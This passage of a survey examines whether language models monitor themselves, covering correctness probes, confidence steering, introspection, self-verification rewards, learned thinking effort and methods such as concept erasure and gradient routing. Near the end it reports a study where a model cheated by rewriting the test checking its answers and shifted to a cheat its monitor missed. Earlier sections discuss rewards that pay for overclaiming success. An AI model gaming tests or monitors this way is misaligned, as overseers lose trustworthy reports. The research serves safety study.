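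*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) shows how much the choice of control can matter. The solver was a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs its layers four times on every token. Kirin used a probe to read the model's hidden states over the first 48 tokens of its reasoning on logic questions, using only responses that had not yet stated an answer. The probe predicted eventual correctness with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the model's token probabilities. But on a second set of 1,164 questions, token probabilities combined with simple features of the question predicted correctness about as well as the hidden states did.

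Kirin then compared a right and a wrong response to the same question, which kept difficulty constant. The probe scored the right one higher in 74% of pairs, so its score reflected more than difficulty. But there were only 73 pairs, and the same test on GSM8K was inconclusive. A language model fine-tuned to read the same 48 tokens did about as well as the probe, so much of the information was also in the text. Ashuach and colleagues likewise found that another model's hidden states are often just as informative.

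A probe may also be detecting the model's own judgement of its answer. Suppose a model wrongly answers that 14 × 14 is 197 and, when asked whether this is correct, gives "yes" a probability of 86%. A probe that detects correctness should score this answer low, while one that detects the model's judgement should score it high. Correctness and the model's judgement usually agree, so Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, collected right answers that the model later rejected and wrong answers that it later endorsed.

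In four models with up to 14 billion parameters, probes trained to separate right answers from wrong ones often gave higher scores to wrong answers that the model endorsed than to right ones. When Lu trained a probe on mathematics and applied it to film trivia, or the reverse, it followed the model's judgement in all eight comparisons, even though its training labels recorded only correctness. The probes used hidden states from before the model was asked to judge its answer. These cases were selected because the model's judgement conflicted with correctness, so they don't show that such probes usually fail. But a probe moved to a new subject may be least useful on errors that the solver would judge correct, where it would matter most for monitoring.

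### Does the solver use the information?

Zhang and colleagues argue that their models fail to use information that probes can extract from them. They ran an 8-billion-parameter model on MATH and stopped it at the first intermediate answer that the probe scored above a threshold. A threshold of 0.85 saved about 24% of the tokens and reduced accuracy from 88.6% to 88.2%, while a threshold of 0.9 saved 19% with no loss of accuracy.

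This shows that the model stops inefficiently, but not that it makes no use of the information. The probe learned its rule from graded answers, and the researchers could choose a threshold that saved tokens. The model may use the same signal with a stricter threshold, or combine it with a habit of rechecking. Testing this requires changing the signal inside the model and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes.

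The usual method is activation steering, in which researchers add a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to a model's hidden states as it runs. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, applied it to the decision to abstain. They gave Gemma 3 27B factual questions with four possible answers and the option of choosing none. Their steering vector was the average hidden state on 25 high-confidence questions minus the average on 25 low-confidence ones. They added or subtracted this vector on 500 other questions.

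The model abstained on 66.5% of the questions when the researchers steered its confidence down as far as they tried, and on 7.0% when they steered it up. As it answered more questions, its accuracy on them fell from 59.2% to 53.7%, which one would expect if it should have withheld the extra answers. The researchers couldn't steer GPT-4o, so they measured its confidence before offering it the option to abstain. Confidence affected later abstention about ten times as much as question difficulty did.

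This is the best evidence here that a solver uses self-information, but it has two weaknesses. The researchers ranked their high- and low-confidence questions by how much more probability the model gave to its best answer than to abstaining, so the vector partly represents the choice it was meant to influence. The models had also all been instruction-tuned, which may have taught them when to decline, so the result doesn't show that pretraining alone produces this behaviour.

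Like Lu's probes, stated confidence seems to reflect whether the model will stand by its answer more than whether the answer is right. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) asked models to answer a question, state their confidence and later decide whether to show the answer to a user. In eight combinations of model and dataset, confidence stated on a verbal scale predicted that decision better than it predicted correctness, by 0.05 to 0.26 in AUROC. Token probabilities mostly showed no such gap. Steering Gemma 4 along a direction linked to stated confidence changed how often the model abstained.

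The causal evidence is weaker for progress. *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (2026) steers a model towards or away from hidden states associated with finishing, which shortens or lengthens its reasoning. Small changes alter accuracy by only about one percentage point, while large ones cause repetitive loops. These states therefore help control when the model stops, but they could do that without containing any estimate of how much work remains. Kirin tried to improve a model's answers by steering along probe directions, but every attempt failed, so a direction that predicts an outcome may not control it.

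### Models that can describe their own training

A model can also learn about its own habits. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on examples of a behaviour without describing it. One model learned to prefer risky lotteries and, when asked about its predisposition, answered "Risk-seeking", according to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. Another learned from examples of insecure code and could state "The code I write is insecure", as *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) recounts. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) describes this untrained ability as unreliable. The ability adds little to a confidence estimate because it concerns general tendencies, not whether a particular answer is right. But it bears directly on whether a solver could form a self-model.

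The mechanism may be very simple. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) found that the smallest possible adapter could produce the effect, and that a single steering vector could reproduce it. If fine-tuning adds much the same push towards risk to every hidden state, the push could affect both which lottery the model chooses and how it describes its attitude to risk. The model would not have to examine its past choices. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) notes that self-descriptions get worse when the behaviour appears only after a trigger. This mechanism would explain that limitation too, because the push may be absent when the question does not contain the trigger.

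The most detailed follow-up uses preferences that a model could not guess from common sense. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) trained Qwen3 models to choose products for 100 fictitious characters, each with random hidden weights for five attributes. For instance, a character called Gregor Samsa might weight a washing machine's noise at −100 and its capacity at +50, with each attribute measured from 0 to 1. A machine with noise 0.5 and capacity 0.9 would score −5, and one with noise 0.2 and capacity 0.4 would score 0, so the model should choose the second. The training data contained only the choices, not the weights.

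The researchers then asked the model, in a separate session, how heavily it had weighted each attribute, and compared its reports with the weights they inferred from its choices. After 1,000 training steps, the 32-billion-parameter model chose well, but its reports had a correlation of only 0.25 with the inferred weights. After 3,000 steps the correlation was 0.83, although training had never included a report. Smaller Qwen3 models learned to choose about as well but not to report accurately. The correlation was negative at 4 and 8 billion parameters, and Atkinson and colleagues could not explain why.

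The change seems to depend on where the model stores the preferences. The accurate version stored them five or six layers earlier, perhaps early enough for the parts of the network that produce descriptions to use them. Atkinson and colleagues tested this idea on a 14-billion-parameter model that had failed to report accurately. Its reports became markedly more accurate when they trained adapters on only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers.

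An accurate report might still be a lucky guess or a separately learned fact. To check whether choices and reports shared a cause, the researchers built 32 pairs of models that chose equally well but differed in how accurately they reported. They found the adapter weights that mattered most for one task, switched off the rest, and tested the model on the other task. The accurate reporters needed only one-twelfth to one-eighth as many sets of weights to recover the same share of the adapter's effect. Their reports therefore came largely from the same stored preferences as their choices. The method distinguishes groups of models but can't reliably classify a single model, and it covers only adapters trained on a simple artificial task.

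### Is the information about the solver?

A model can use information about itself without representing it as its own. Singh and colleagues point out that a model uses its hidden states to judge the sentiment of a text, yet nobody concludes that it is introspecting. They compare real introspection to a program that can get a description of the values in its memory and act on it, whereas an ordinary program just uses the values. An observer can't tell the two apart from a model's answers alone. A simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the hidden states grow too large could detect tampering well without representing anything as its own.

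Jack Lindsey of Anthropic added vectors for particular concepts to Claude models' hidden states and found that the models sometimes reported an injected thought. Singh and colleagues reproduced the effect in open models, including Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B. They also tested the models without altering their hidden states, using a prompt that told the model it was obsessed with a certain concept. Both models often reported an injected thought in this case too, and they could not reliably tell the two cases apart even when prompt manipulation was one of the available answers. Their reports may therefore reflect a general sensitivity to anything unusual.

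In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 models on data that made them broadly harmful, then on data that reversed the change. The models rated themselves as more harmful before the reversal than after it, so their ratings followed their behaviour. But fine-tuning could also change how a model rates any assistant, so this would be better evidence of a self-representation if the models' ratings of other AI systems stayed the same.

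Atkinson and colleagues' models come closest to providing the evidence about internal mechanisms that Singh and colleagues demand, but the preferences the models reported belonged to characters such as Gregor Samsa. The shared weights show that a report about a preference can have the same cause as the choices it describes, though not that the model connects that preference with itself. The experiment would work equally well if the model represented only Samsa and not itself.

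## Does training pull verifiers and controllers into the solver?

Atkinson and colleagues never rewarded their models for describing their own preferences, yet the largest model learned to do so accurately. Developers can also deliberately train a solver to assess itself, often using an external module that already assesses it as the teacher. A solver internalizes a function when it starts to perform one that an external module performed first.

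Ordinary training already gives a solver some incentive to predict an outside verifier's verdict. Suppose a solver's first drafts are right half the time, and it can repair half of the flawed ones if it detects the flaws. The verifier grades only the final version. A solver that can't predict the verdict on its draft earns the reward on 50% of problems, while one that predicts it perfectly earns it on 75%. Training should therefore favour weights that predict the verdict, even though nobody asks for a prediction. In the experiments that measured the effect of this incentive, however, it was small until the trainers also rewarded the prediction itself.

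### A prover that learned from its verifier

DeepSeekMath-V2, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in November 2025, writes proofs in ordinary mathematical prose that Lean's kernel can't check. Shao, Luo and colleagues (*DeepSeekMath-V2*, 2025) first trained a separate verifier. They collected 17,503 competition problems requiring proofs, had a model attempt them, and had mathematicians grade a sample of the attempts. A complete and rigorous proof scored 1, a sound one with small errors or omissions 0.5, and a fatally flawed one 0. The verifier learned to list a proof's flaws and give the proof a score *s*′. Its reward was 1 − |*s*′ − *s*|, where *s* is the mathematicians' score.

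The verifier could still earn this reward on a flawed proof by giving the right score and justifying it with flaws that weren't there. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a meta-verifier on expert grades of the verifier's reports. It checks whether the listed flaws exist and justify the score, and the verifier's reward is multiplied by the result. By the meta-verifier's own grading, the average quality of the reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's scores stayed as accurate as before.

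The proof generator then trained with the verifier's score as its reward. It could use the verifier's criticism to improve a proof. But when it had to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to claim success even where the verifier easily found flaws. The team's new reward paid for both parts of the response:

*R* = 0.76 · *s* + 0.24 · (1 − |*s*′ − *s*|) · *m*

Here *s* is the verifier's score for the proof, *s*′ is the generator's own score for it, and *m* is the meta-verifier's grade for the self-assessment. A response in the wrong format earns nothing. If *m* is 1, the main cases are:

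| Proof | Generator's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Fatally flawed | 1 (perfect) | 0 |
| Fatally flawed | 0 (flawed) | 0.24 |
| Small errors | 1 | 0.50 |
| Small errors | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| Correct | 0 | 0.76 |
| Correct | 1 | 1 |

The generator earns a reward of 0.24 for admitting a fatal flaw and another 0.76 for repairing it, so it does best to find and fix flaws before it answers.

The reward doesn't train the generator to report calibrated confidence. Suppose a proof has a 60% chance of being correct and a 40% chance of being fatally flawed. A self-score of 1 earns 0.60 on average, a score of 0.5 earns 0.58, and a score of 0 earns 0.55. A score of 1 maximizes the expected reward whenever the chance of being correct is above one half, so a generator that is 60% sure does best by giving the same score as one that is 99% sure.

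The two modules also came to share weights. In each round of training, Shao and colleagues trained the verifier first and then initialized the generator with its weights. From the second round on, the verifier started from a model that had learned both to verify and to generate. In the last two rounds, repeated checks by the verifier and meta-verifier replaced human graders.

The final generator could work alone, grading and revising each proof until it gave the proof full marks or reached eight attempts. On problems from the shortlist for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, its proofs improved with more attempts, and those it rated highest were better than average. DeepSeek's own verifier graded the proofs in that test, so the generator and verifier may miss the same errors.

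For the hardest problems, the model wrote 64 proofs and checked each one 64 separate times. It then revised the best ones for up to 16 rounds, or until a proof passed all 64 checks. Mathematicians graded these results. The model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 Olympiad and four of six at the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, with partial credit for a fifth. On the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition, it scored 118 out of 120, compared with a best human score of 90.

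One network had therefore learned to do the work of both modules. In the heavy search, though, the analyses still ran separately from the writing, and fixed rules outside the network determined which proofs to keep and when to stop. The network also did not necessarily gain a self-model, because a verifier can find a gap in a proof without representing whose proof it is.

### An answer and a verdict in one pass

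In *FABSVer*, Pan, Bao and colleagues (2026) tested the same idea on problems with known answers, so they needed no learned verifier. Their models write a solution and then a verdict, "correct" or "incorrect", in one response. A right answer earns 1 if the verdict is "correct" and 0.5 if it is "incorrect". A wrong answer earns 0.25 if the model labels it "incorrect" and nothing if it labels it "correct".

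They compared Qwen2.5 models trained this way with models that an earlier study had trained on correct answers alone. The averages over five mathematics benchmarks were:

| Model size | Answers only: right answers | Answers only: right verdicts | FABSVer: right answers | FABSVer: right verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 24.0% | 26.8% | 26.6% | 79.8% |
| 3 billion | 32.5% | 35.8% | 33.9% | 77.0% |
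| 7 billion | 41.7% | 46.6% | 44.1% | 73.7% |

The models trained on answers alone gave right verdicts only slightly more often than right answers. A model that always claimed success would produce much the same pattern. At 7 billion parameters, this training lowered the share of right verdicts from 50.5% to 46.6%.

FABSVer's figures overstate how well the models verify answers, because small models fail most of these problems. The smallest model solved only 4.6% of AIME24, so a constant verdict of "incorrect" would have been right 95.4% of the time, compared with 91.7% for the model's own verdicts. Averaged over all five benchmarks, the constant verdict would score 73.4% for the smallest model and 55.9% for the largest. The smallest model beat that baseline by only about six points, and the largest by about 18.

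Pan and colleagues also found that early in training, the models judged almost all their answers correct. Their verdicts became more accurate only because more of their answers were correct, which the researchers call free-riding. Once the answers improved more slowly, the models could raise their reward only by identifying their own errors, and they began to do so.

This reward allows a good deal of overclaiming. If an answer has a chance *p* of being right, claiming success earns *p* on average and admitting failure earns 0.25 + 0.25*p*, so claiming success earns more whenever *p* is above one third. Anyone who uses such a verdict to decide which answers to withhold would need to allow for this overclaiming.

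### Paying for an accurate probability

To get a solver to state a probability, a trainer can use a proper scoring rule, a penalty that is lowest on average when the stated confidence equals the true chance of being right. The Brier score is one. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, combined it with the usual reward for a right answer:

*R* = *a* − (*q* − *a*)²

Here *a* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *q* is the model's stated confidence. At 90% confidence, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one earns −0.81. If the answer's true chance of being right is *p*, the average reward is highest at *q* = *p*, where it equals *p*². Since *p*² rises with *p*, the model also earns the most on average by giving the answer most likely to be right.

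The reward needs the term for right answers because, with the Brier penalty alone, a model could score perfectly by giving answers that are certain to be wrong and stating zero confidence. Using logarithmic loss as the penalty can bring this problem back even with that term. An answer with an even chance of being right, given with an honest 50% confidence, then earns 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence earns 0.

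Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, and separately on mathematics. As the external alternative, they trained a second 7-billion-parameter model to predict whether the solver's answers were right. The results, with AUROC for ranking and ECE for calibration, were:

| Training and method | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE | AUROC, new tasks | ECE, new tasks |
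|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, right answers only | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| The same, with outside classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| HotpotQA, confidence reward | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics, right answers only | 72.9% | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| The same, with outside classifier | 72.9% | 0.78 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| Mathematics, confidence reward | 72.7% | 0.67 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.25 |

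On mathematics, the outside classifier ranked answers clearly better than the solver's own confidence did. The solver caught up, with an AUROC of 0.78, when it was first trained on 500 written analyses of uncertainty from another model, but its accuracy on other subjects then fell from 50.9% to 43.8%. On new tasks, the solver's own confidence ranked answers better than the classifier did and was usually better calibrated, though its calibration error of 0.21 was still large. Damani and colleagues suggest that the solver's confidence might draw on the representations that produced the answer.

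The training did more than teach the model to write about its doubts. The HotpotQA model's calibration error was 0.09 even when the researchers told it to state a confidence without first analysing its uncertainty. The ordinary model's error was still 0.34 when they had it write such an analysis. *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on the same kind of reward, but also uses the confidence a model expresses about its reasoning.

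A model that states its confidence after answering can grade the answer it has just given. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) prevented this by asking a model a trivia question in one session and asking whether it knew the answer in a separate session. A "yes" earned 2 points if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong, while a "no" earned 1 point either way. They trained the model with an evolution strategy, which makes many copies of the model with small random changes to the weights, scores each copy, and moves the model towards the changes that scored best.

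They measured the result with *d*′, a statistic from signal detection theory:

*d*′ = Φ⁻¹(hit rate) − Φ⁻¹(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of "yes" replies on questions the model answers correctly, and the false-alarm rate is the share of "yes" replies on questions it gets wrong. Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion into a distance on the normal curve. If a model's replies carry no information, the two rates are equal and *d*′ is 0, however often the model replies "yes". For a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the published figures imply that training raised the hit rate from about 23% to 71% and the false-alarm rate from 15% to 31%. Its *d*′ rose from 0.29 to 1.02, slightly above the 0.94 of GPT 5.2, although GPT 5.2 answered far more of the questions correctly.

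The ability also carried over to newly learned facts. Park and colleagues taught a smaller model facts about invented events, then trained its self-assessment only on real trivia. Its *d*′ on the invented facts rose from 0.20 to 0.65. The model might still have been responding to familiar wording, if the questions it could answer were mostly those it had practised. But which questions are familiar depends on the model's own training, so its replies reflect more than how hard a question looks. This method comes closest of those here to training a self-model, because the correct reply depends on what this particular model can recall.

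### Learning how long to think

Training can also move the controller's job of setting effort into the solver. In length-controlled training, someone outside the solver still chooses the response length and the solver learns only to keep to it, so the length can't respond to how the work is going. Ha, Pu and colleagues (2025), in *From "Aha Moments" to Controllable Thinking*, compared their own method with one of this kind, LCPO. LCPO cut a 14-billion-parameter model's average response from 7,316 tokens to 5,894, but accuracy fell from 76.0% to 72.5%.

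*Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* instead trains the model to reason only as much as a problem deserves. It scores each chain of reasoning *z* on a question *x* with the known answer *y*:

reward = ln *P*(*y* | *x*, *z*) − ln *P*(*y* | *x*) − γ · length(*z*)

The difference between the two logarithms measures how much the reasoning raised the model's own probability of the right answer, and γ is the penalty per token. If the probability rises from 0.2 to 0.8, the gain is ln 4, or about 1.39. With a penalty of 0.005 per token, the net gain is 0.39 for a chain of 200 tokens and −0.11 for a chain of 300.

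In each round of training, the model writes four chains of reasoning per question, a program keeps those that score above the average for that question, and the model trains on them. After five rounds, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model used 32% fewer tokens than with STaR, a similar method that rewards only right answers, and scored slightly higher (63.5 against 61.9). A 3-billion-parameter model used 23% fewer. Both also reasoned less on problems they could solve without reasoning. The scoring formula is a version of the value of computation, but it needs the right answer, so it can be used only in training. After training, the model has to determine from the question alone when more reasoning would be worthwhile.

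Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet (2026), in *Learning When to Think*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to choose its own effort with the first word of its response: NoThink, Short or Long. The model therefore does the job of a separate router. A correct answer at 256 tokens gets a reward of 1.25 in NoThink, 1.18 in Short and 1.00 in Long. The reward for NoThink and Short falls as the response gets longer, while the reward for Long stays the same. Training also counts an answer as wrong if it comes after 1,024 tokens in NoThink or after 3,000 in Short.

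On MATH500, the trained model's average response fell 41%, from 4,796 tokens to 2,811, and its accuracy fell from 79.6% to 78.2%. It chose NoThink most often on the easiest problems and Long on the hardest, although it had never received their difficulty ratings. Judging by models trained to use a single mode, a model with any fixed level of effort would need about 27% more tokens to reach the same accuracy. The trained model saved 76% of the tokens on GSM8K's easier problems, but only 12% on two years of AIME problems, nearly all of which need long reasoning.

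An earlier version with two modes and no caps had failed on a number puzzle. Within 50 training steps the model chose the same mode every time, and "Short" responses were as long as "Long" ones. This was partly because the puzzle's solutions are all short, so there was little to gain from choosing. Kassenaar and colleagues added the caps so that choosing a brief mode would have consequences. The solver therefore learned to control its own effort only while an outside program enforced the limits.

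### Control as a separate part of the solver's text

MERA, the design that Ha and colleagues compared with LCPO, is a halfway arrangement. One model writes both the reasoning and the control, but in separately labelled segments. To teach it, the researchers first used an external controller:

1. A solver works on a problem until it writes a word such as "wait" or "alternatively".
2. A larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, takes over. It assesses the reasoning so far and advises the solver to continue, go back or stop.
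3. The solver resumes with that advice in its text, and the two take turns until the problem is done.
4. The solver trains on the combined transcripts and learns to write both parts.
5. A final stage of reinforcement learning adjusts only the control segments, rewarding advice that resembles the reference advice.

With a 7-billion-parameter solver, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 71.2% to 76.0%, and average response length fell from 7,488 tokens to 4,680. On AIME24, the number of control statements the model wrote per problem fell from 44 to 17, and their average length rose from 15 tokens to 37.

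Ha and colleagues also compared MERA with a setup in which an outside model wrote the control segments during the test. On MATH500, the outside controller took 763 seconds per question, against 171 for MERA, and MERA's accuracy was 3.1% higher. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of where control is placed, because the internal controller had extra training for this job while the outside model apparently worked from a prompt. The outside model's size and the constant switching may also account for much of the delay. Dong and colleagues compared an outside supervisor with a solver trained to finish early and found that the two performed about equally well.

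An engineer can still read the control statements separately, or have another program replace them, because the segments have labels. Neither is possible when the control is only a tendency in the weights, as in the model trained on the value of computation.

### The end of Claude's fixed thinking budget

A similar change has happened in commercial products. Developers using earlier Claude models could set a thinking budget in tokens for each request. As Anthropic's *Extended thinking* explains, the minimum was 1,024 tokens, and the model thought on every request, though it could stop well short of the budget. Anthropic has deprecated this setting for the 4.6 generation, and models from 4.7 onwards reject it.

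According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, newer Claude models decide for each request whether to think and how much. They may answer a simple factual question at once and work through a difficult bug at length. Developers still have two outside controls. They can choose one of five effort levels, from "low" to "max", which guide the model without guaranteeing any number of tokens. They also set a hard cap on the whole output, including thinking.

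The softer control has limits. Even the wording of a request can change how often Claude thinks, but asking the small model Haiku 5.5 to answer without deliberating doesn't reliably reduce its thinking. The hard cap applies to each request separately, and a single task can involve many requests when Claude uses tools, so a developer who wants to limit the whole task has to keep a separate count.

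OpenAI made a similar change when it moved from the GPT-5 router to a single model with an effort slider. Neither case shows that internal control is more accurate. In its documentation, Anthropic recommends the new arrangement for work that mixes easy and hard requests, but doesn't compare it with the old one. It says fixed budgets are still useful where delays or costs must be predictable.

### Will self-controlling systems win?

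Gwern's 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* gives a general reason to expect this trend. It distinguishes Tool AIs, which only supply information while people approve and carry out every action, from Agent AIs, which act for themselves. Gwern argued that tools would be less intelligent, efficient and economically valuable than agents, because every problem is ultimately a reinforcement-learning problem. Choosing what to compute next is also an action. If training can improve that choice, a system that makes it for itself should outcompete one that waits for an outside controller, and buyers will prefer it even if nobody intended to build a self-monitoring machine.

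The move away from thinking budgets fits this prediction, as does Damani and colleagues' finding that trained confidence performed better on new tasks. But the prediction is about competition between whole systems, and one system can combine both kinds of component. For example, a much smaller agent could direct a very large model trained to predict fixed data, with the large model supplying most of the system's ability. A self-controlling solver also doesn't have to displace outside modules. In the mathematics experiment, the outside classifier ranked answers better than the solver trained on the confidence reward alone.

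Exact checkers have the strongest case for staying outside the solver. AlphaProof learned to forecast its own search, but Lean's kernel still decided whether each proof was valid. A solver that predicted the kernel's verdict perfectly would avoid failed attempts, but a reader with no independent reason to trust the solver would have little reason to rely on its prediction. Hard limits also remain useful, because the person who pays for the tokens may want less thinking than would give the best answer, and a cap enforces that preference whatever the model has learned.

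Learned verifiers are easier to absorb into the solver, but the solver also absorbs their mistakes. Suppose DeepSeek's verifier always missed one kind of gap. A proof with that gap would earn the full reward of 1 if the generator also rated it perfect. Training would then teach the generator both to write such proofs and to approve them, so its self-check would not catch the gap. Shao and colleagues reduced this risk by retraining the verifier on the generator's newest proofs, which were the hardest to judge. They also had mathematicians grade the competition proofs, although the model had already checked each one 64 times.

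## Can a design keep the solver ignorant of itself?

Since training can pull a monitor's work into the solver, an engineer who wants a self-ignorant solver has to block the routes by which it could learn about itself. There are at least five, and every barrier has a cost:

| Route | Barrier | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| The training data contain the solver's own outputs | Train only on text it did not write | Rules out reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its own attempts |
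| Training rewards accurate self-assessment | Reward only the answer | The solver's stated confidence is unreliable, so an outside module has to estimate it |
| Training rewards good work within a budget | Hide the budget | The solver can't pace itself, and a cutoff may waste an unfinished attempt |
| The input contains the solver's past scores | Withhold the scores | A search has less guidance and may need more samples |
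| The solver shares weights with its monitor | Use separate weights, with no training signal from the monitor | Someone has to train and run a second model |

Freezing the solver's weights and running the search outside it, as FunSearch does, prevents the solver from learning about itself through training, though past scores can still reach it through its input. Freezing also gives up any gains from further training. For example, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, used reinforcement learning to raise a Qwen3-8B model's success rate on an arithmetic puzzle by about 16 percentage points.

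### Leaks in the barriers

A solver trained under a hidden token limit still has an incentive to finish within it. Suppose training stops half of all attempts at 2,000 tokens and half at 8,000, without telling the solver which limit applies. One method takes 1,500 tokens and succeeds half the time. Another takes 6,000 and succeeds 80% of the time when it can finish. Overall, the short method succeeds in 50% of attempts and the long one in only 40%, so training favours the short method because of how long the solver's own attempts take. To prevent this, training must also stop penalising long attempts.

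Keeping the solver's outputs out of its training data may not be enough either. Ackerman and Panickssery (2024), in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, gave a model one text at a time and asked whether it had written it. The chat model distinguished its own texts from human ones on three of four datasets, with 57% to 66% accuracy, while the base model did no better than chance. They attribute the difference to the chat model's experience with its own outputs after pretraining. But when given pairs of texts of equal length, the chat model could barely tell its own from those of other chat models. It may therefore be recognising a style that chat models share, which it could also learn from other models' outputs.

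A solver's descriptions of itself may be easier to prevent. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, traced them through the training of two families of small models, with 410 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The standard denial of consciousness was almost absent from the pretraining text but common in the example dialogues used for fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on such dialogues, the models talked about being an AI in the first person by default. For one family, the dialogues came to about 0.6 billion tokens, compared with 4 trillion in pretraining, so an engineer could screen them fairly easily. Screening would change how the solver talks about itself, but probably not the calibration that base models acquire from ordinary text.

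### Erasing a concept from hidden states

If the barriers leave some self-information in the solver, an engineer could try to erase it. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess about a concept exactly when the average hidden state is the same for every class. To hide from every linear probe whether an answer will be right, it is therefore enough to equalise the average states before right and wrong answers. LEACE does this with the smallest possible change:

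*r*(*x*) = *x* − *W*⁺*PW*(*x* − E[*X*])

Here *x* is a hidden state and E[*X*] is the average state. *W* rescales the states so that all directions vary equally and independently, *P* keeps only the directions correlated with the concept, and *W*⁺ reverses the rescaling. Suppose each state has two uncorrelated numbers, and right and wrong answers are equally common. The numbers average (3, 2) before right answers and (1, 2) before wrong ones. LEACE sets the first number to its overall average, 2, in every state and leaves the second unchanged.

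The original target was gender in the representations of short biographies produced by the language model BERT. After erasure, linear classifiers did no better than guessing at the person's gender, while their accuracy in predicting the person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. Erasing parts of speech from every layer of larger models did much more damage. LLaMA 7B's prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, whereas erasing random directions had no measurable effect. The damage depends on how heavily a model relies on the erased concept, so erasing a model's information about itself could do almost no harm or a great deal.

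The guarantee covers only linear classifiers. If the first number is always 2 before right answers and is 1 or 3 equally often before wrong ones, the averages match, but a nonlinear probe can separate the two perfectly. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that information can also remain within groups of tasks. A number might be higher before right answers than before wrong ones in mathematics, but lower in trivia. The two differences could cancel in the overall average, yet a linear probe used only on mathematics would still work. Belrose and colleagues also left open whether a network trained under such a constraint would learn to encode the concept nonlinearly. A successor, *MANCE* (2026), can run on top of LEACE, and the paper compares it with Obliviator, a nonlinear method. Its tests erase targets such as safety labels and the attributes of faces, not a solver's information about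 itself.

Other experiments have come closer to erasing self-information:

- Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, used a related linear method to erase the signal that separates right from wrong answers, and detection fell to chance. But they supplied the answers themselves, so the signal concerned whether a statement was true, not whether the model would succeed.
- *Reading the Room* (2026) removed a direction that tracks a world model's own confusion. This changed the model's routing decisions in three of five training runs but did not clearly change its prediction error in any.
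- Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, edited the internal marker that distinguishes a model's own messages from other people's.

The third experiment is the most direct test of removing something like a self-representation. Li and colleagues placed identical text in messages labelled as coming from the model, the user or the system. Of 25 open models, 13 represented their own messages differently from the other messages, and seven of those could also say which messages were theirs. The researchers edited six of these seven, testing one of them in two modes. They set the values along eight directions in each layer to what they would have been if the user had written the text. The models then claimed their own messages at most 7% of the time, but still correctly answered at least 93% of questions about simple arithmetic or the message's content.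 The edits also changed the role some models took in a guessing game with no questions about who had written anything.

The marker depends on the label on a message, regardless of who wrote the text, and has no known connection to the model's reliability. An engineer could get a similar effect without editing the model by putting the model's earlier drafts in messages labelled as the user's. Self-descriptions that a model learns in fine-tuning may be harder to remove in one step, because *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* found separate representations for different tasks.

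### Confining what the solver learns

Gradient routing controls where a network stores what it learns. In training, a gradient determines how much each weight changes. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) multiply the gradients by a mask that depends on the training example. For selected examples, the mask lets only a reserved part of the network learn. After training, the engineer deletes that part.

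Cloud and colleagues tested this on a small model trained on children's stories, a fifth of which mentioned forests or trees. When all of those stories were labelled, leaving them out of training made the removal hardest to undo. When some labels were missing, gradient routing worked better than leaving out the labelled stories. They suggest that the reserved part also helps to predict the unlabelled forest stories, so the rest of the network has less need to learn about forests. However, gradient routing made the model worse at the other stories, and the damage increased as more data was routed.

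Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, used an improved version to remove knowledge of biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. Restoring it took 92 million tokens of biology text, compared with 13 million after a standard unlearning method. The improved version slowed training on general knowledge by 6%.

Ward and colleagues used gradient routing to address the problem of a solver learning to satisfy its monitor. Their model could cheat on the arithmetic puzzle by rewriting the test that checked its answer, and the monitor could detect only one form of cheating. When training penalised detected cheating, the model switched to a form the monitor missed, using it on about 26% of attempts. With gradient routing, the monitor's verdict determined which weights an attempt could change but did not affect the reward. After the researchers deleted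 the reserved weights, the model hardly cheated. The method weakens the incentive to predict the monitor, because doing so does not increase the solver's reward.

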